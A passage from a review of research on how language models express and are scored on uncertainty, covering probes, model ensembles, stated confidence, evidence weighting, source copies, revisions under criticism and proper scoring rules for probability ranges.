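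Probes on LLaMA 7B scored an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.94 when predicting the certainty of models with 30 and 65 billion parameters on Wikipedia articles written after the models' training. A rule that used only the small model's entropy scored 0.54. The same probes scored between 0.79 and 0.88 on computer code, European Parliament proceedings and a question-and-answer site, although they were trained only on Wikipedia. For the Pythia models, scores on those texts ranged from 0.67 to 0.80. These tests excluded borderline words. Including them lowered accuracy in one LLaMA experiment from the high 80s to about 75 per cent.

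A second test, which needs no larger model, checks whether the small model copies a possible completion placed in front of the text. The model should copy it if it is uncertain because it lacks a fact, but not if it is uncertain because the text has many good continuations. The test reached an AUROC of about 0.7 with LLaMA 7B but was barely better than guessing with Pythia.

Of these methods, the probe comes closest to measuring responsiveness to new information, one component of analytic confidence, because it predicts whether a better-informed model would give a confident answer. But the large model is only a stand-in for new information. If neither model can supply the date the bridge opened, the method classifies the date as unknowable, even though the town archive may have it. Probes also work on single words rather than claims, and they require access to a model's internals, which most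 users of commercial chatbots don't have.

### Five versions of one model

Manchingal and colleagues use the ranges from their committee of five fine-tuned versions to decide whether a model should answer. Each version adds its own small set of weights, trained with different settings on a different resample of the data, to the same unchanged base model. Under interval dominance, the system gives a single answer only when that answer's lower probability is above the upper probability of every other answer. Otherwise, it returns all the answers that the rule has not excluded.

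A developer who knows how much harm mistakes do can set a threshold, but doesn't have to. If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the lower probability should be at least 4/(1 + 4), or 80 per cent.

On multiple-choice questions, three base models with 7 to 9 billion parameters gave a single answer 73 to 91 per cent of the time, and 89 to 98 per cent of those answers were right. On CoQA, a collection of free-form questions about a passage, the rule let the models answer only 31 to 48 per cent of the time. That fell to between 4 and 8 per cent when the researchers swapped in the wrong passage.

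Much of the benefit comes simply from having five versions. Manchingal and colleagues averaged the same five and used the entropy of the average as a warning sign. With the Gemma model, this entropy and the lower probability were equally good at detecting errors on the two multiple-choice collections, with AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.83. The ranges had a clearer advantage at detecting a wrong passage, scoring 0.88 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, against 0.72 for the best score from the average. With the Qwen model, however, a measure of disagreement based on the average did better than the ranges at this too.

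The versions can agree for reasons other than the evidence. The Gemma versions settled on one answer for 97 per cent of a set of harmful requests, compared with 38 per cent of harmless ones, because safety training had taught all of them to refuse. They can also agree on a factual error that all five inherit from the base model. Running five versions also costs five times as much as running one.

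### What the stated figures leave in doubt

Asking the model is the only one of these methods that both takes little compute and is open to any user, so it matters whether the replies mean what they appear to mean. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the confidence scores that 30 open models stated, from 0 to 10, with the probabilities the models internally gave to their chosen answers. Across eight classification tasks, the two had an average correlation of 0.135 for individual answers, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Averages over whole tasks and models correlated at 0.48, so a chart of averages can look reassuring even when the score for a particular answer is nearly useless as a guide to the model's internal probability.

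Further training to follow instructions widened the average gap between stated scores and actual accuracy, from 19 percentage points for base models to 29 for instruction-tuned models. Many scores were near the top of the scale, which makes it hard to distinguish a good answer from a doubtful one. Criticism, praise and even irrelevant text before the question raised the scores and weakened their link to the internal probabilities. Telling a model to base its score on those probabilities made no significant difference.

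Zhang and colleagues point out that the internal probabilities are not ground truth either. A written score could differ from them because it contains extra information, as Kumaran and colleagues found in Gemma 3. Weak scores can still be useful. In a small test where GPT-4.1 nano answered each question 16 times, a plain majority vote was right 73 per cent of the time, and a vote weighted by the model's scores was right 78 per cent of the time.

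Verbal hedges have a similar problem. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a phrase such as "I am not very sure" may reflect a learned style rather than the model's knowledge.

Asking for more detail can even make the probability itself worse. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) asked models for five weighted estimates, which form a rough second-order curve. One item described a keen birdwatcher and asked how likely he was to be a long-haul lorry driver who belonged to a birdwatching club. The model's direct answer was 2 per cent. Its five estimates ranged from 0.5 to 5 per cent, with a weighted average of 1.925 per cent, almost the same as the direct answer.

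Other items changed more. Jhang registered 45 tests in advance, some about the models' ordinary biases and some about the effect of asking for five estimates. Eleven confirmed a difference, but only one difference was clearly large enough to matter by the study's standard. In that test, gpt-oss-120b was told how a story had turned out, so it should have given that outcome 100 per cent. Asking for five estimates increased its error by about 10 percentage points.

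A later experiment on four other models used problems with exact answers. Some required the model to update a probability given new evidence. Others gave either the success rates or the failure rates of two groups and asked for the overall success rate. The table shows the average error in percentage points.

| Prompt | Updating on evidence | Success and failure rates |
|---|---|---|
| One estimate | 5.05 | 7.89 |
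| Work through the arithmetic first | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| Several estimates, no weights | 7.75 | 0.08 |
| Several estimates with weights | 10.51 | 2.13 |

Several estimates helped with the second kind of problem and hurt with the first, but doing the arithmetic worked best for both. The damage came from asking for weights rather than from using them. When Jhang ignored the weights in the last row and took a plain average of the same estimates, the error on the updating problems barely changed, from 10.51 to 10.56.

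Each of these problems has one correct probability that follows from the numbers given, so a model that calculated it correctly should have given the same estimate every time. A spread of estimates therefore reflects bad arithmetic or an attempt to satisfy the prompt, but a user could easily mistake it for a sign of thin evidence. In another preregistered test, making the model commit to a single estimate before listing the others did not reliably help. A developer who wants both a probability and a range would do better to request them in separate calls, so that asking for the range cannot affect the probability.

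## Whether a model's stated uncertainty follows the quality of its evidence

The letter-shifting puzzle could not show whether GPT-5 mini's ranges followed its evidence or its accuracy, because extra examples improved both. A better test varies which way the evidence points independently of how good it is. The model's probability should follow the direction of the evidence, and its confidence rating should follow the quality.

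### Four versions of one question

Suppose a model is asked whether a ferry sailed on a certain day in 1962. In two versions of the question, it gets a single anonymous report, either that the ferry sailed or that it did not. In the other two, it gets five independent records, such as a harbour log and a passenger's diary, which all indicate that the ferry sailed or all indicate that it did not.

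The right answers can be calculated exactly if the ferry sailed on half of all days, anonymous reports are right 60 per cent of the time, and each record is right 70 per cent of the time. Five agreeing records then give odds of (7/3)⁵, or about 69 to 1, that they are right.

| Evidence | Probability that the ferry sailed | Analytic confidence |
|---|---|---|
| One anonymous report that it sailed | 60% | Low |
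| One anonymous report that it did not | 40% | Low |
| Five independent records that it sailed | 99% | High |
| Five independent records that it did not | 1% | High |
| Five reprints of the anonymous report that it sailed | 60% | Low |

A model should give its evidence the same rating for "sailed" and "did not sail" when the evidence is equally good. If the rating is higher for "sailed", the model is rating the conclusion instead of the evidence.

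A model could pass the first four rows without assessing the evidence. Good evidence moves a probability further from 50 per cent, so the model could call anything near 0 or 100 "high confidence" and anything near 50 "low". Two questions with equal probabilities but different amounts of evidence would reveal this, such as one about a coin that landed heads twice in four tosses and another about a coin that landed heads fifty times in a hundred.

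A model could also treat a longer prompt as better evidence, which is why the table includes the reprints. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) uses a similar control. It compares prompts with copies to prompts with additional evidence, keeping the number of records and characters the same.

### Equal estimates from unequal evidence

In the closest published test, *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) told nine open models, with 8 to 397 billion parameters, about earlier tosses of a coin. Some prompts listed every outcome in order and others gave only the totals, which for this purpose are the same evidence. The researchers then added sixteen new tosses and measured how far each model's estimate moved.

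Suppose the earlier record is 32 heads in 64 tosses, and 12 of the 16 new tosses are heads. Someone who began with a flat curve should go from 50 per cent to 45/82, or 55 per cent. Someone who treated the 64 tosses as if they were only 16 would go to 21/34, or 62 per cent. From movements like these, the researchers worked out how many tosses the earlier estimate was worth to the model:

weight = number of new tosses × (effect of the old evidence ÷ effect of the new evidence)

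For an ideal observer, the two effects are 64/82 and 16/82, which gives a weight of 64. Across the nine models, the weight of 64 tosses ranged from 20 to 53 when they were presented as a list and from 9 to 151 when they were presented as totals. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest.

The stated number of tosses had little effect on models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. When the number rose from 8 to 64, the weight should have grown eightfold, but it changed by a factor of between 0.7 and 3.5. The wording of the question also mattered. For the largest model, totals from 64 tosses were worth 9 tosses when it was asked how many heads to expect in the next hundred, and 25 when it was asked how probable heads was on the next toss.

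Letting three of the models reason before answering mostly fixed this. They wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the sum. They then gave the 64 tosses a weight of 58 to 67, whether the tosses came as a list or as totals, though a model that miscounted answered from its wrong count. Among commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight near 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave totals only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of a list.

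Some current models take the amount of evidence into account, at least when it is easy to count. But Li, Wu and colleagues inferred the weight from how the estimates moved and did not ask the models for a rating. They leave open whether a model can predict how far new evidence would move its estimate, as it would need to do to report responsiveness.

### Passages of different quality

Most evidence does not come as a count. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, gave GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o questions about science, trivia and school mathematics, together with a helpful passage or an altered version of it. The models answered and stated the probability that they were right. These are GPT-4o's results on 200 science questions:

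| Evidence supplied | Average stated probability | Answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 73% |
| The original passage | 98.6% | 91.5% |
| About half of the passage | 94.8% | 82% |
| The passage plus sentences that contradict it | 97.7% | 90.5% |
| Only contradicting sentences | 87.5% | 67.5% |
| A passage about another question | 86.1% | 70% |
| The right answer, reached by guesswork or vague memory | 90.2% | 88% |

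The stated probability moved in the right direction for good and partial passages, but not far enough. Accuracy varied by 24 percentage points, while the stated probability varied by less than 13. An irrelevant passage should have left the stated probability unchanged, but lowered it by 6 points. Passages from a different field lowered it less than passages on other questions in the same field.

The fourth row, where the sources disagreed, is the most interesting for analytic confidence. An analyst whose sources contradicted one another would normally report lower confidence, even if she could tell which source was right. GPT-4o's stated probability fell by only 1 point, which was reasonable for a probability because its accuracy also fell by only 1 point. But a user who saw only the 97.7 per cent would not learn that the sources disagreed.

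The worst failure was in mathematics. When given only contradicting sentences, GPT-3.5-turbo got 2.3 per cent of problems right but gave its answers an average probability of 93 per cent.

A second experiment kept the answer in the passage the same and varied the passage's reliability. The passage could cite a reputable source or an anonymous post, a recent finding or an old one, a controlled experiment or a witness, and could give much detail or little. The models stated higher probabilities when the evidence was stronger. But reputable sources and extra detail sometimes made their answers less accurate even as their stated confidence rose. The probabilities the models assigned to the words of their answers did not consistently follow the strength of the evidence.

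This covers half of the crossed design, because the quality varied while the passage always pointed to the right answer. Kim and colleagues recorded only the probability of being correct, so the results don't show whether a separate rating would have followed quality more closely.

### "May", "must" and "know"

People also express evidence and certainty through ordinary verbs. Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen (2025), in *Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models*, use a linguistic framework that separates the two. Evidence can be direct or indirect, and a speaker's commitment to a claim can be full, partial or neutral. They tested whether eight Llama and Qwen models could choose the right verbs.

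The first experiment tested whether models chose between "has to" and "may" according to the evidence. In each story, a toy is in one of three boxes. "Has to" is correct if the story rules out two boxes, and "may" is correct if it rules out only one. Models with 70 to 72 billion parameters chose correctly 80 to 95 per cent of the time, and models with 7 to 8 billion did so 51 to 72 per cent of the time, where guessing would score 50. The models did better with "has to" than with "may", so they tended to claim too much when the evidence left two boxes open.

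In the second experiment, models chose between "know", "believe" and "doubt". In one story, Ella sees a pear in a bottle and leaves, then Hunter moves it to an envelope. The narrator can say "I know the pear is in the envelope", but only "I believe Ella will look in the bottle", because that is an inference about her mind. The larger models scored 61 to 73 per cent and the smaller ones 36 to 57 per cent. Half of the statements had no support in the story, so a model that always answered "doubt" would have scored 50 per cent. No model got all eight statements about a story right more than 5.6 per cent of the time.

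These scores show that the models handled directly stated facts better than inferences. But the test can't show whether they distinguish evidence from commitment, because one verb has to express both. "I believe" could mean that the evidence is indirect or that the speaker is only fairly sure. The test also doesn't compare kinds of direct and indirect evidence, such as seeing the pear and hearing about it from Hunter. The models date from 2024, and newer ones would probably do better on stories this simple.

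### Sources and copies

A chatbot that searches the web has to judge the quality of its sources. In *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025), models without background information on the publishers treated all retrieved documents as equally valid, and they did better when the prompt described each source's credibility. But a description can also mislead, since *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a claim about where a message came from changed the message's influence even when nothing in the conversation confirmed the claim.

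*Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that models preferred institutional sources, but that repeating information from a less credible source could reverse that preference.

Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, examined 200,000 English news articles and found near-copies of 19 per cent at other outlets, mostly because of wire services, shared ownership or syndication. They then invented false claims about invented people and asked four models whether each claim was true. The table shows how often the models answered yes.

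| Evidence | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three identical reprints | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three reports in different words | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Three reprints, with a note that they share one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |

The two small models, Llama 3.2 and phi4, clearly treated reprints as confirmation, and the note hardly affected them. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rise from 64 to 76 per cent may be due to chance, but the model accepted every claim that came in three different wordings. A language model can reword an article in seconds, so different wording is poor evidence of separate reporting.

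The number of outlets also mattered. Llama 3.2 accepted none of the claims when all three reprints came from one outlet, but 71 per cent when they came from different outlets. Several editors' decisions to run a story could be slight evidence for it, but they hardly justify such a large increase.

In another round the models could answer "Unsure", which is the closest this study comes to a rating of the evidence. After one report, Gemini 2.5 Pro called 11 per cent of the claims true and answered "Unsure" for the rest. It called 59 per cent true after three reprints and all of them true after three differently worded reports. With the note about the shared source, it answered "Unsure" for every claim, as a careful reader would.

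Newer models can discount reports that share a source almost perfectly if the prompt explains how the sources work. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, gave models six reports, three from each of two sources. Each report was right 65 per cent of the time, and the prompt stated how closely the errors in reports from the same source were related. Three agreeing reports from one source are worth three independent reports if their errors are unrelated, but only one if they are copies.

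| Correlation within a source | Exact worth of three agreeing reports | Probability they justify, starting from 50% | Worth to Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 87% | 3.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 74% | 2.64 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 69% | 2.18 |
| 1 (copies) | 1.00 | 65% | 2.91 |

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came within about 0.002 of the exact worth at both middle levels. Haiku gave shared reports too much weight, and GPT-6 Luna stayed too close to the starting probability. Haiku and Luna ran with reasoning switched off, which may explain much of the gap.

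Telling a model to "count each source once", a common remedy, can make its estimates worse. Opus and Sol followed that instruction exactly even when the errors were unrelated, so they discarded useful evidence and answered as if the three reports justified only 65 per cent, when they justified 87. On the web, nobody tells a model how correlated its sources' errors are. It has to notice that two articles share a source before it can discount them, and these experiments don't test whether it does.

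### Revising an answer under pressure

A model's reaction to disagreement is another sign of how much it relies on its evidence. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city. The researchers then told them what a made-up second model had answered and how often it was right.

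Suppose a model gives its answer an 80 per cent chance of being right, and an adviser who is right 70 per cent of the time disagrees. The odds that the answer is right should fall from 4:1 to about 1.7:1 (4 × 3/7), or 63 per cent, so the model should be less sure but keep its answer. On average, Gemma 3 12B reacted to disagreement 2.6 times as strongly as it should have. In this example, its confidence would fall to about 37 per cent and it would switch answers. It reacted to agreement by about the right amount.

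Gemma even reacted to uninformative advice. An adviser who is right half the time on a two-way question is no better than a coin toss, and the prompt stated this. Gemma still switched more than half the time when it had given its original answer less than a 77 per cent chance of being correct. Some of this was random variation, because the model sometimes changed its answer without any advice.

In all of these trials, the researchers hid the model's first answer from it. When they showed it the answer, the model gave that answer a probability about 21 percentage points higher, although it had no new information. Opposing advice then changed its answer 39 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent when the first answer was hidden. In effect, the model treated its earlier answer as evidence. GPT-4o and o1-preview showed a similar bias toward answers they could see.

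Real evidence is harder to weigh than advice from someone with a known record. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) showed models up to sixteen published results one at a time and asked for the probability of a related biological hypothesis, such as that a drug suppresses a certain gene in a certain type of cancer cell. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol adjusted their probabilities in the right direction on average, and only slightly after inconclusive results.

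The size of the models' revisions was less reliable. Igoe and colleagues compared each change in the odds with how often the hypotheses turned out to be right. Models overreacted, so a result that led a model to multiply its odds by ten might have justified multiplying them by only three or four. The order of the results also affected the answers. Models gave too little weight to evidence about drugs that work in the same way as the one being assessed, and too much to broad summaries that were only indirectly relevant. Both frontier models ranked hypotheses better than chance, but their Brier scores were no better than if they had said 50 per cent every time.

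### Revisions that can be predicted

On average, a coherent believer's revisions have no predictable direction. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this into a test. They had a separate model read a chain of reasoning and estimate the probability that it expressed at each stage, and then fitted a line:

change in probability = constant + score × starting probability

The score is zero if the starting probability does not predict the change. A positive score means that high probabilities tend to rise relative to low ones. Of 54 set-ups that used step-by-step reasoning, 51 had positive scores. The average was 0.04 for forecasting questions and 0.10 for contested opinions from an online forum. At 0.10, a claim that starts at 80 per cent gains 6 percentage points more in one step than a claim that starts at 20 per cent.

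He and colleagues conclude that reasoning made the models more confident in their first opinions. Errors in measuring the starting probability probably don't explain the result, because a measurement that is too high by chance makes the next change look too low, which would push the score below zero.

But excessive caution could also produce a positive score. If a forecaster says 60 per cent about claims that are nearly always true and 40 per cent about claims that are nearly always false, good evidence will predictably move her away from 50, and her revisions will improve her forecasts. In the forecasting tests, however, larger scores went with worse Brier scores, which fits entrenchment better than excessive caution. The models were also mostly reasoning without new outside evidence, so the study is better evidence of how their own reasoning leads them to a view than of how they respond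 to facts.

A cleaner test checks a model's probabilities against its own predictions. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) draws possible observations from a model's predictions, updates the model on each, and averages the resulting probabilities. The average should equal the model's current probability. Suppose a chatbot gives a 60 per cent chance that the ferry has sailed, and a 70 per cent chance that the harbour log will record that it did. If the chatbot would move to 90 per cent after a favourable log and 20 per cent after an unfavourable one, its average later probability is 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 20, or 69 per cent, so its current estimate should be 69 per cent rather than 60.

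By their formula, a gambler could exploit that 9-point gap to win up to 0.09/1.09, or about 8 per cent, of such a believer's money without risk. Reason and colleagues applied the test to statistical models, not chatbots. The test doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so a developer could use it on questions that nobody can settle. However, a model can pass it and still be wrong.

### Asking for the rating itself

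Nearly all of these experiments measured either the probability that a claim or answer was right or only which answer the model chose. A few studies in climate science and medicine, including Tayebi Arasteh's, have included a separate rating of the evidence.

Genetics provides another test because specialists record the direction and strength of laboratory evidence separately. They record whether a study suggests that a genetic variant is harmful or harmless, and rate the evidence as supporting, moderate, strong or very strong. In *Large Language Models for Variant-Centric Functional Evidence Mining* (2026), two models could often work out the direction from published papers, but they matched the specialists' strength rating only 34 to 36 per cent of the time. Random guessing among the four levels would match 25 per cent of the time. The details that determine strength, such as how well researchers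 had validated the laboratory test, were often in figures or supplements, so the models may not have had all the evidence the specialists used.

No published study appears to have asked a model for both a probability and a confidence rating while varying the direction and quality of its evidence independently. The coin experiment would need only one more question. Before showing the model the new tosses, a researcher could ask it how good the evidence for its estimate was, and then compare that rating with how far the estimate moved. After 12 heads in 16 new tosses, an estimate based on 32 heads in 64 should rise from 50 to 55 per cent, while one based on 2 heads in 4 should rise to 68. If the model's ratings reflected the quality of its evidence, it would have rated the evidence from 64 tosses higher.

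## How a statement of confidence can be scored

A probability is easy to grade because the Brier score needs only the outcome and gives a forecaster no reason to lie. But when each question has only one outcome, no scoring rule can make honesty about both the probability and the uncertainty around it the uniquely best strategy. Grading both therefore requires repeated outcomes or some substitute for them.

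### Why honesty pays under the Brier score

Suppose a forecaster believes that a claim has probability p and reports r. She expects a score of (1 − r)² with probability p, and r² otherwise:

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

Her report affects only (r − p)², which is zero when r equals p and positive otherwise. Only an honest report therefore minimizes her average penalty, which makes the rule *strictly* proper. Misreporting by 10 percentage points raises her average penalty by 0.01, and misreporting by 20 points raises it by 0.04.

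Betting prices lack this property. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*, describe a bookmaker who must name one price at which she will either buy or sell a ticket that pays £1 if an event happens. If the gambler already knows whether it will happen, she will lose money at any price between £0 and £1. A bookmaker who thinks the event is 60 per cent likely should therefore name £1 instead of 60p, because she then loses nothing if the ticket pays. De Finetti, whose betting prices Yang and colleagues adapted for language models, turned to the Brier score in response to problems like this.

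The proof assumes that the forecaster cares only about her expected score. Suppose an analyst is forecasting whether a company will collapse, and her employer rewards good scores with shares in that company. The shares are worthless if it collapses, so she would do best to report 0 per cent whatever she believes.

### One outcome reveals only the average

Now suppose she submits a whole curve over the possible chances, Q, instead of one number. Any rule that uses a single outcome consists of two scores for each curve, S(Q, true) and S(Q, false). If the chance is p, she expects p × S(Q, true) + (1 − p) × S(Q, false). She does not know p, so she averages over the curve she really believes, which replaces p with that curve's mean, m:

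expected score = m × S(Q, true) + (1 − m) × S(Q, false)

The width of her real curve therefore doesn't affect her expected score. Someone who believes Beta(2,2) about the barely tested coin and someone who believes Beta(50,50) about the well-tested one expect the same score as each other from any given report. A report that is best for one is also best for the other, so no rule can make an honest report the uniquely best choice for both.

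The same gap appears when a grader looks at a large set of claims. In one world, every claim has a 50 per cent chance of being true. In another, as in the drawer of biased coins, half the claims have a 10 per cent chance and half have a 90 per cent chance, and the forecaster can't tell which are which. With one outcome per claim, her record of 50 per cent forecasts looks the same in both worlds, however many claims there are. Two independent outcomes per claim separate them:

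| Two outcomes for the same claim | Every claim at 50% | Half at 10%, half at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Both true | 25% | 41% |
| One true, one false | 50% | 18% |
| Both false | 25% | 41% |

The two outcomes agree 50 per cent of the time in the first world and 82 per cent in the second. A hundred pairs would almost always show which world the forecaster is in.

### Penalties that set the uncertainty themselves

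Machine-learning researchers ran into this problem when they tried to train models to output curves. One popular training rule averages the Brier score over the curve, as if the model drew a probability at random from the curve and were scored on it. If the outcome y is 1 for true and 0 for false, and m is the curve's mean, the average is (y − m)² plus the curve's variance, so any width makes the score worse. For a mean of 50 per cent, Beta(2,2) scores 0.30, Beta(50,50) scores 0.2525, and a claim to know that the chance is exactly 50 per cent scores 0.25.

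Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) prove in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* that under every convex loss, including the Brier and logarithmic scores, the best report is complete certainty about the chance, however little data there is. After a single toss that lands heads, for example, the best report is complete certainty that the coin always lands heads.

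A common remedy adds a penalty for moving away from a flat curve. Bengs and colleagues set two minimal requirements for such a rule. Reported uncertainty should shrink on average as data accumulate, and the report should settle on the truth with unlimited data. They prove that too weak a penalty violates the first requirement and too strong a penalty violates the second, but their bounds don't cover some penalties of intermediate strength.

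The simulations indicate how much the penalty matters. The table converts their results for a fair coin into the width, in percentage points, of a uniform distribution with the same entropy. The last row gives the width for someone who starts with a uniform distribution and updates it on equal numbers of heads and tails.

| Strength of the penalty | 10 tosses | 1,000 tosses | 100,000 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
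| None | A single value | A single value | A single value |
| 0.1 | 17 | 2.9 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 59 | 6.3 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 99 | 29 | 2.9 |
| Updating a flat curve | 57 | 6.5 | 0.7 |

The designer would have to know the coin's probability of heads to choose the strength. A strength of 0.5 looks about right, but it gives almost the same width for a coin that lands heads 5 per cent of the time. That width is 6.1 points after 1,000 tosses, when it should be only about 2.8.

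Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, then looked for any loss that would work. They argue that two broad classes of loss cannot be proper. The first class contains nearly continuous losses under which a report scores better exactly when it gives a higher average probability to what happened. The second contains losses under which some report scores better despite giving a lower average probability to what happened, and also meets a technical condition. For yes-or-no questions, that condition means that the report scores better than some other report whatever happens, so anyone who honestly held the belief in the other report would score better by lying.

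The claim about the first class seems too strong, because the Brier score of the curve's mean belongs to that class and is proper. But the practical conclusion still holds, because this score ignores the curve's width and so is not strictly proper. Bengs and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the rule comparing a curve over chances with an outcome. It would need to compare the curve with the chances themselves, which nobody observes.

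### Why ranges have the same problem

*Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 2011; journal version 2012) shows that no scoring rule for probability ranges, given as lower and upper probabilities, is strictly proper if the score is a single real number that changes continuously with the forecast.

No continuous score can give everyone a positive reason to report their range honestly. A range of 20 to 40 per cent can be changed gradually into 60 to 80 per cent either by sliding it upwards or by widening it to 20 to 80 and then narrowing it. On both routes, the score a range receives if the claim is true must pass through every value between its starting and finishing values, so two different ranges must share the same score for "true". One of them scores at least as well as the other for "false", so it is at least as good in every case. Someone who honestly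 holds the other range therefore has no positive reason to report it.

The philosopher Joyce holds that accuracy is what makes beliefs rational, and also that thin evidence calls for a set of probabilities. In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use a slightly more general version of the theorem to argue that he cannot consistently hold both views.

Schervish and colleagues show that when a forecaster holds a range of probabilities but must submit one number, what an ordinary proper score reveals about her range depends on how she makes decisions. If she follows maximin, which guards against the worst case, she will report 50 per cent under the Brier score whenever her range includes it, whether the range is 45 to 55 or 0 to 100. If her range is 60 to 80, she will report 60. If she instead accepts any forecast that is best under at least one of her probabilities, the forecasts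 she accepts are exactly her credal set, the full set of probabilities she holds. A grader could recover that set by learning every forecast she would accept, but a single submitted forecast shows only one member.

### Predicting pairs

All of these results assume one outcome per question. If a second outcome is available, the grader can ask how probable it is that the two agree and score the answer with the Brier score. For a curve with mean m and variance v, the honest answer is 1 − 2m(1 − m) + 2v, so a grader who knows m can work out v from the answer. The honest answer is 60 per cent for the barely tested coin and 50.5 per cent for the well-tested one. But someone who holds the wide curve and reports the narrow one worsens her score by only about 0.009 per pair on average, so the grader needs many pairs to detect the misreport.

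Johnson and colleagues build this into training. They give a model two independent answers to each question, for example from two randomly chosen annotators. The model learns to predict the first answer, and then the second with the first in view. If it already knows how answers to that question vary, seeing one of them doesn't help, much as a student who knows the material gains nothing by copying. The amount by which the model "cheats" therefore measures what it doesn't know:

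variance = P(first true) × [P(second true, given that the first was true) − P(first true)]

In the world of 10 and 90 per cent claims, the variance is 0.5 × (0.82 − 0.50), or 0.16. Its square root is 40 percentage points, which is the distance between each claim's chance and the stated 50 per cent. In the other world, the variance is zero. Only training requires pairs. Afterwards, the model can treat its own answer as the first of a pair and measure how much its prediction changes.

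If the model's predictions of pairs are calibrated, this variance equals the average squared gap between its stated probabilities and the true chances. The variance also limits how often large gaps occur. If it is 0.0025, at least 95 per cent of the true chances lie within 22 percentage points of the stated ones. This bound is loose but requires no assumptions about how the world produces the answers. For yes-or-no questions, a separate set of paired answers can also be used to correct a badly calibrated model.

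The method did well on photographs each labelled by more than 50 people, where the task was to predict the share of people who would choose each label. The best pair-trained model predicted a squared error of 0.054, and its actual error was 0.052. Eight ordinary models combined named the objects just as well but predicted an error of 0.014 when their actual error was 0.053. On a harder version with scrambled images, the pair-trained model's prediction rose to 0.153, close to the actual 0.150, while the combined models still predicted 0.014.

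The results for text were less tidy. Johnson and colleagues trained a small language model to describe digits of π, and its rate of false statements usually stayed within the predicted limit. But in rare cases, a confidence figure that should never exceed 1 was 10,000 or more, mostly when the model had written a malformed answer.

### From pairs to the whole curve

Two outcomes per case give only the mean and variance of the chances. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) generalises the idea to k outcomes per case. The method groups the cases to which a model gives the same prediction and records the share of each case's k outcomes that came out true. These shares together become the model's second-order report for every case in the group. A model is *higher-order calibrated* if the mixture of chances it reports matches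 the real mixture among the cases in the group.

For yes-or-no outcomes, their theorem implies that the reported mixture differs from the real one by at most 10 percentage points on average with 25 outcomes per case, and by at most 5 with 100. These bounds assume that each group has enough cases to estimate the shares well. With two outcomes per case, about 1,000 cases per group are enough for a 95 per cent chance of keeping the sampling error within 5 points.

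Pairs of outcomes are also enough to divide the expected Brier score into a part due to chance and a part due to ignorance. The part due to chance is half the rate at which the two outcomes in a pair disagree. In the world of 10 and 90 per cent claims, this is 0.09. The remaining 0.16 of the forecaster's score of 0.25 comes from her inability to tell the claims apart. In the other world, all 0.25 is due to chance.

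The second outcome has to be real. Ahdritz and colleagues give the example of an X-ray that may or may not show that a bone needs a cast, where a second doctor's independent opinion can serve as the second outcome. But two doctors who learned the same mistaken rule will agree, and the model will then predict their opinions with high confidence and be wrong about the bone. They acknowledge that a patient's health outcome happens only once, and that no method could tell their two cases apart without a second draw.

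Plain facts are a more serious problem for chatbots. The chance that a bridge opened in 1911 is either 0 or 100 per cent, and correct repeat checks always agree. If a model gives the claim a probability of m, the variance is therefore always m(1 − m). At 70 per cent, the variance is 0.21 whether the model's answer is based on three documents or is a guess. Predicting pairs helps with questions whose answers vary from one draw to the next, but it can't grade the evidence behind a fixed fact such as a date.

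Researchers are still working on the general problem. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) examines the calibration of second-order classifiers. It cites a February 2026 position paper in which Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman call methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty "fundamentally incomplete".

### Telling the forecaster how her range will be used

*Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) describes a method that does not depend on a second outcome. The decision-maker first tells the forecaster how she will turn a range into a decision, for instance by averaging or guarding against the worst case. The forecaster can then use the same rule to resolve her own indecision, and an ordinary proper score gives her a reason to report the result honestly.

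The scheme picks the decision-maker's rule at random, because one known rule would not be enough to make the forecaster report the true range. If the decision-maker always took the midpoint, for example, 40 to 80 per cent and 50 to 70 per cent would both become 60, and the forecaster would have no reason to prefer the true range. Suppose instead that a coin toss decides whether the decision-maker will use the lower or the upper end. A forecaster who adopts whichever rule comes up then does best by reporting both ends honestly.

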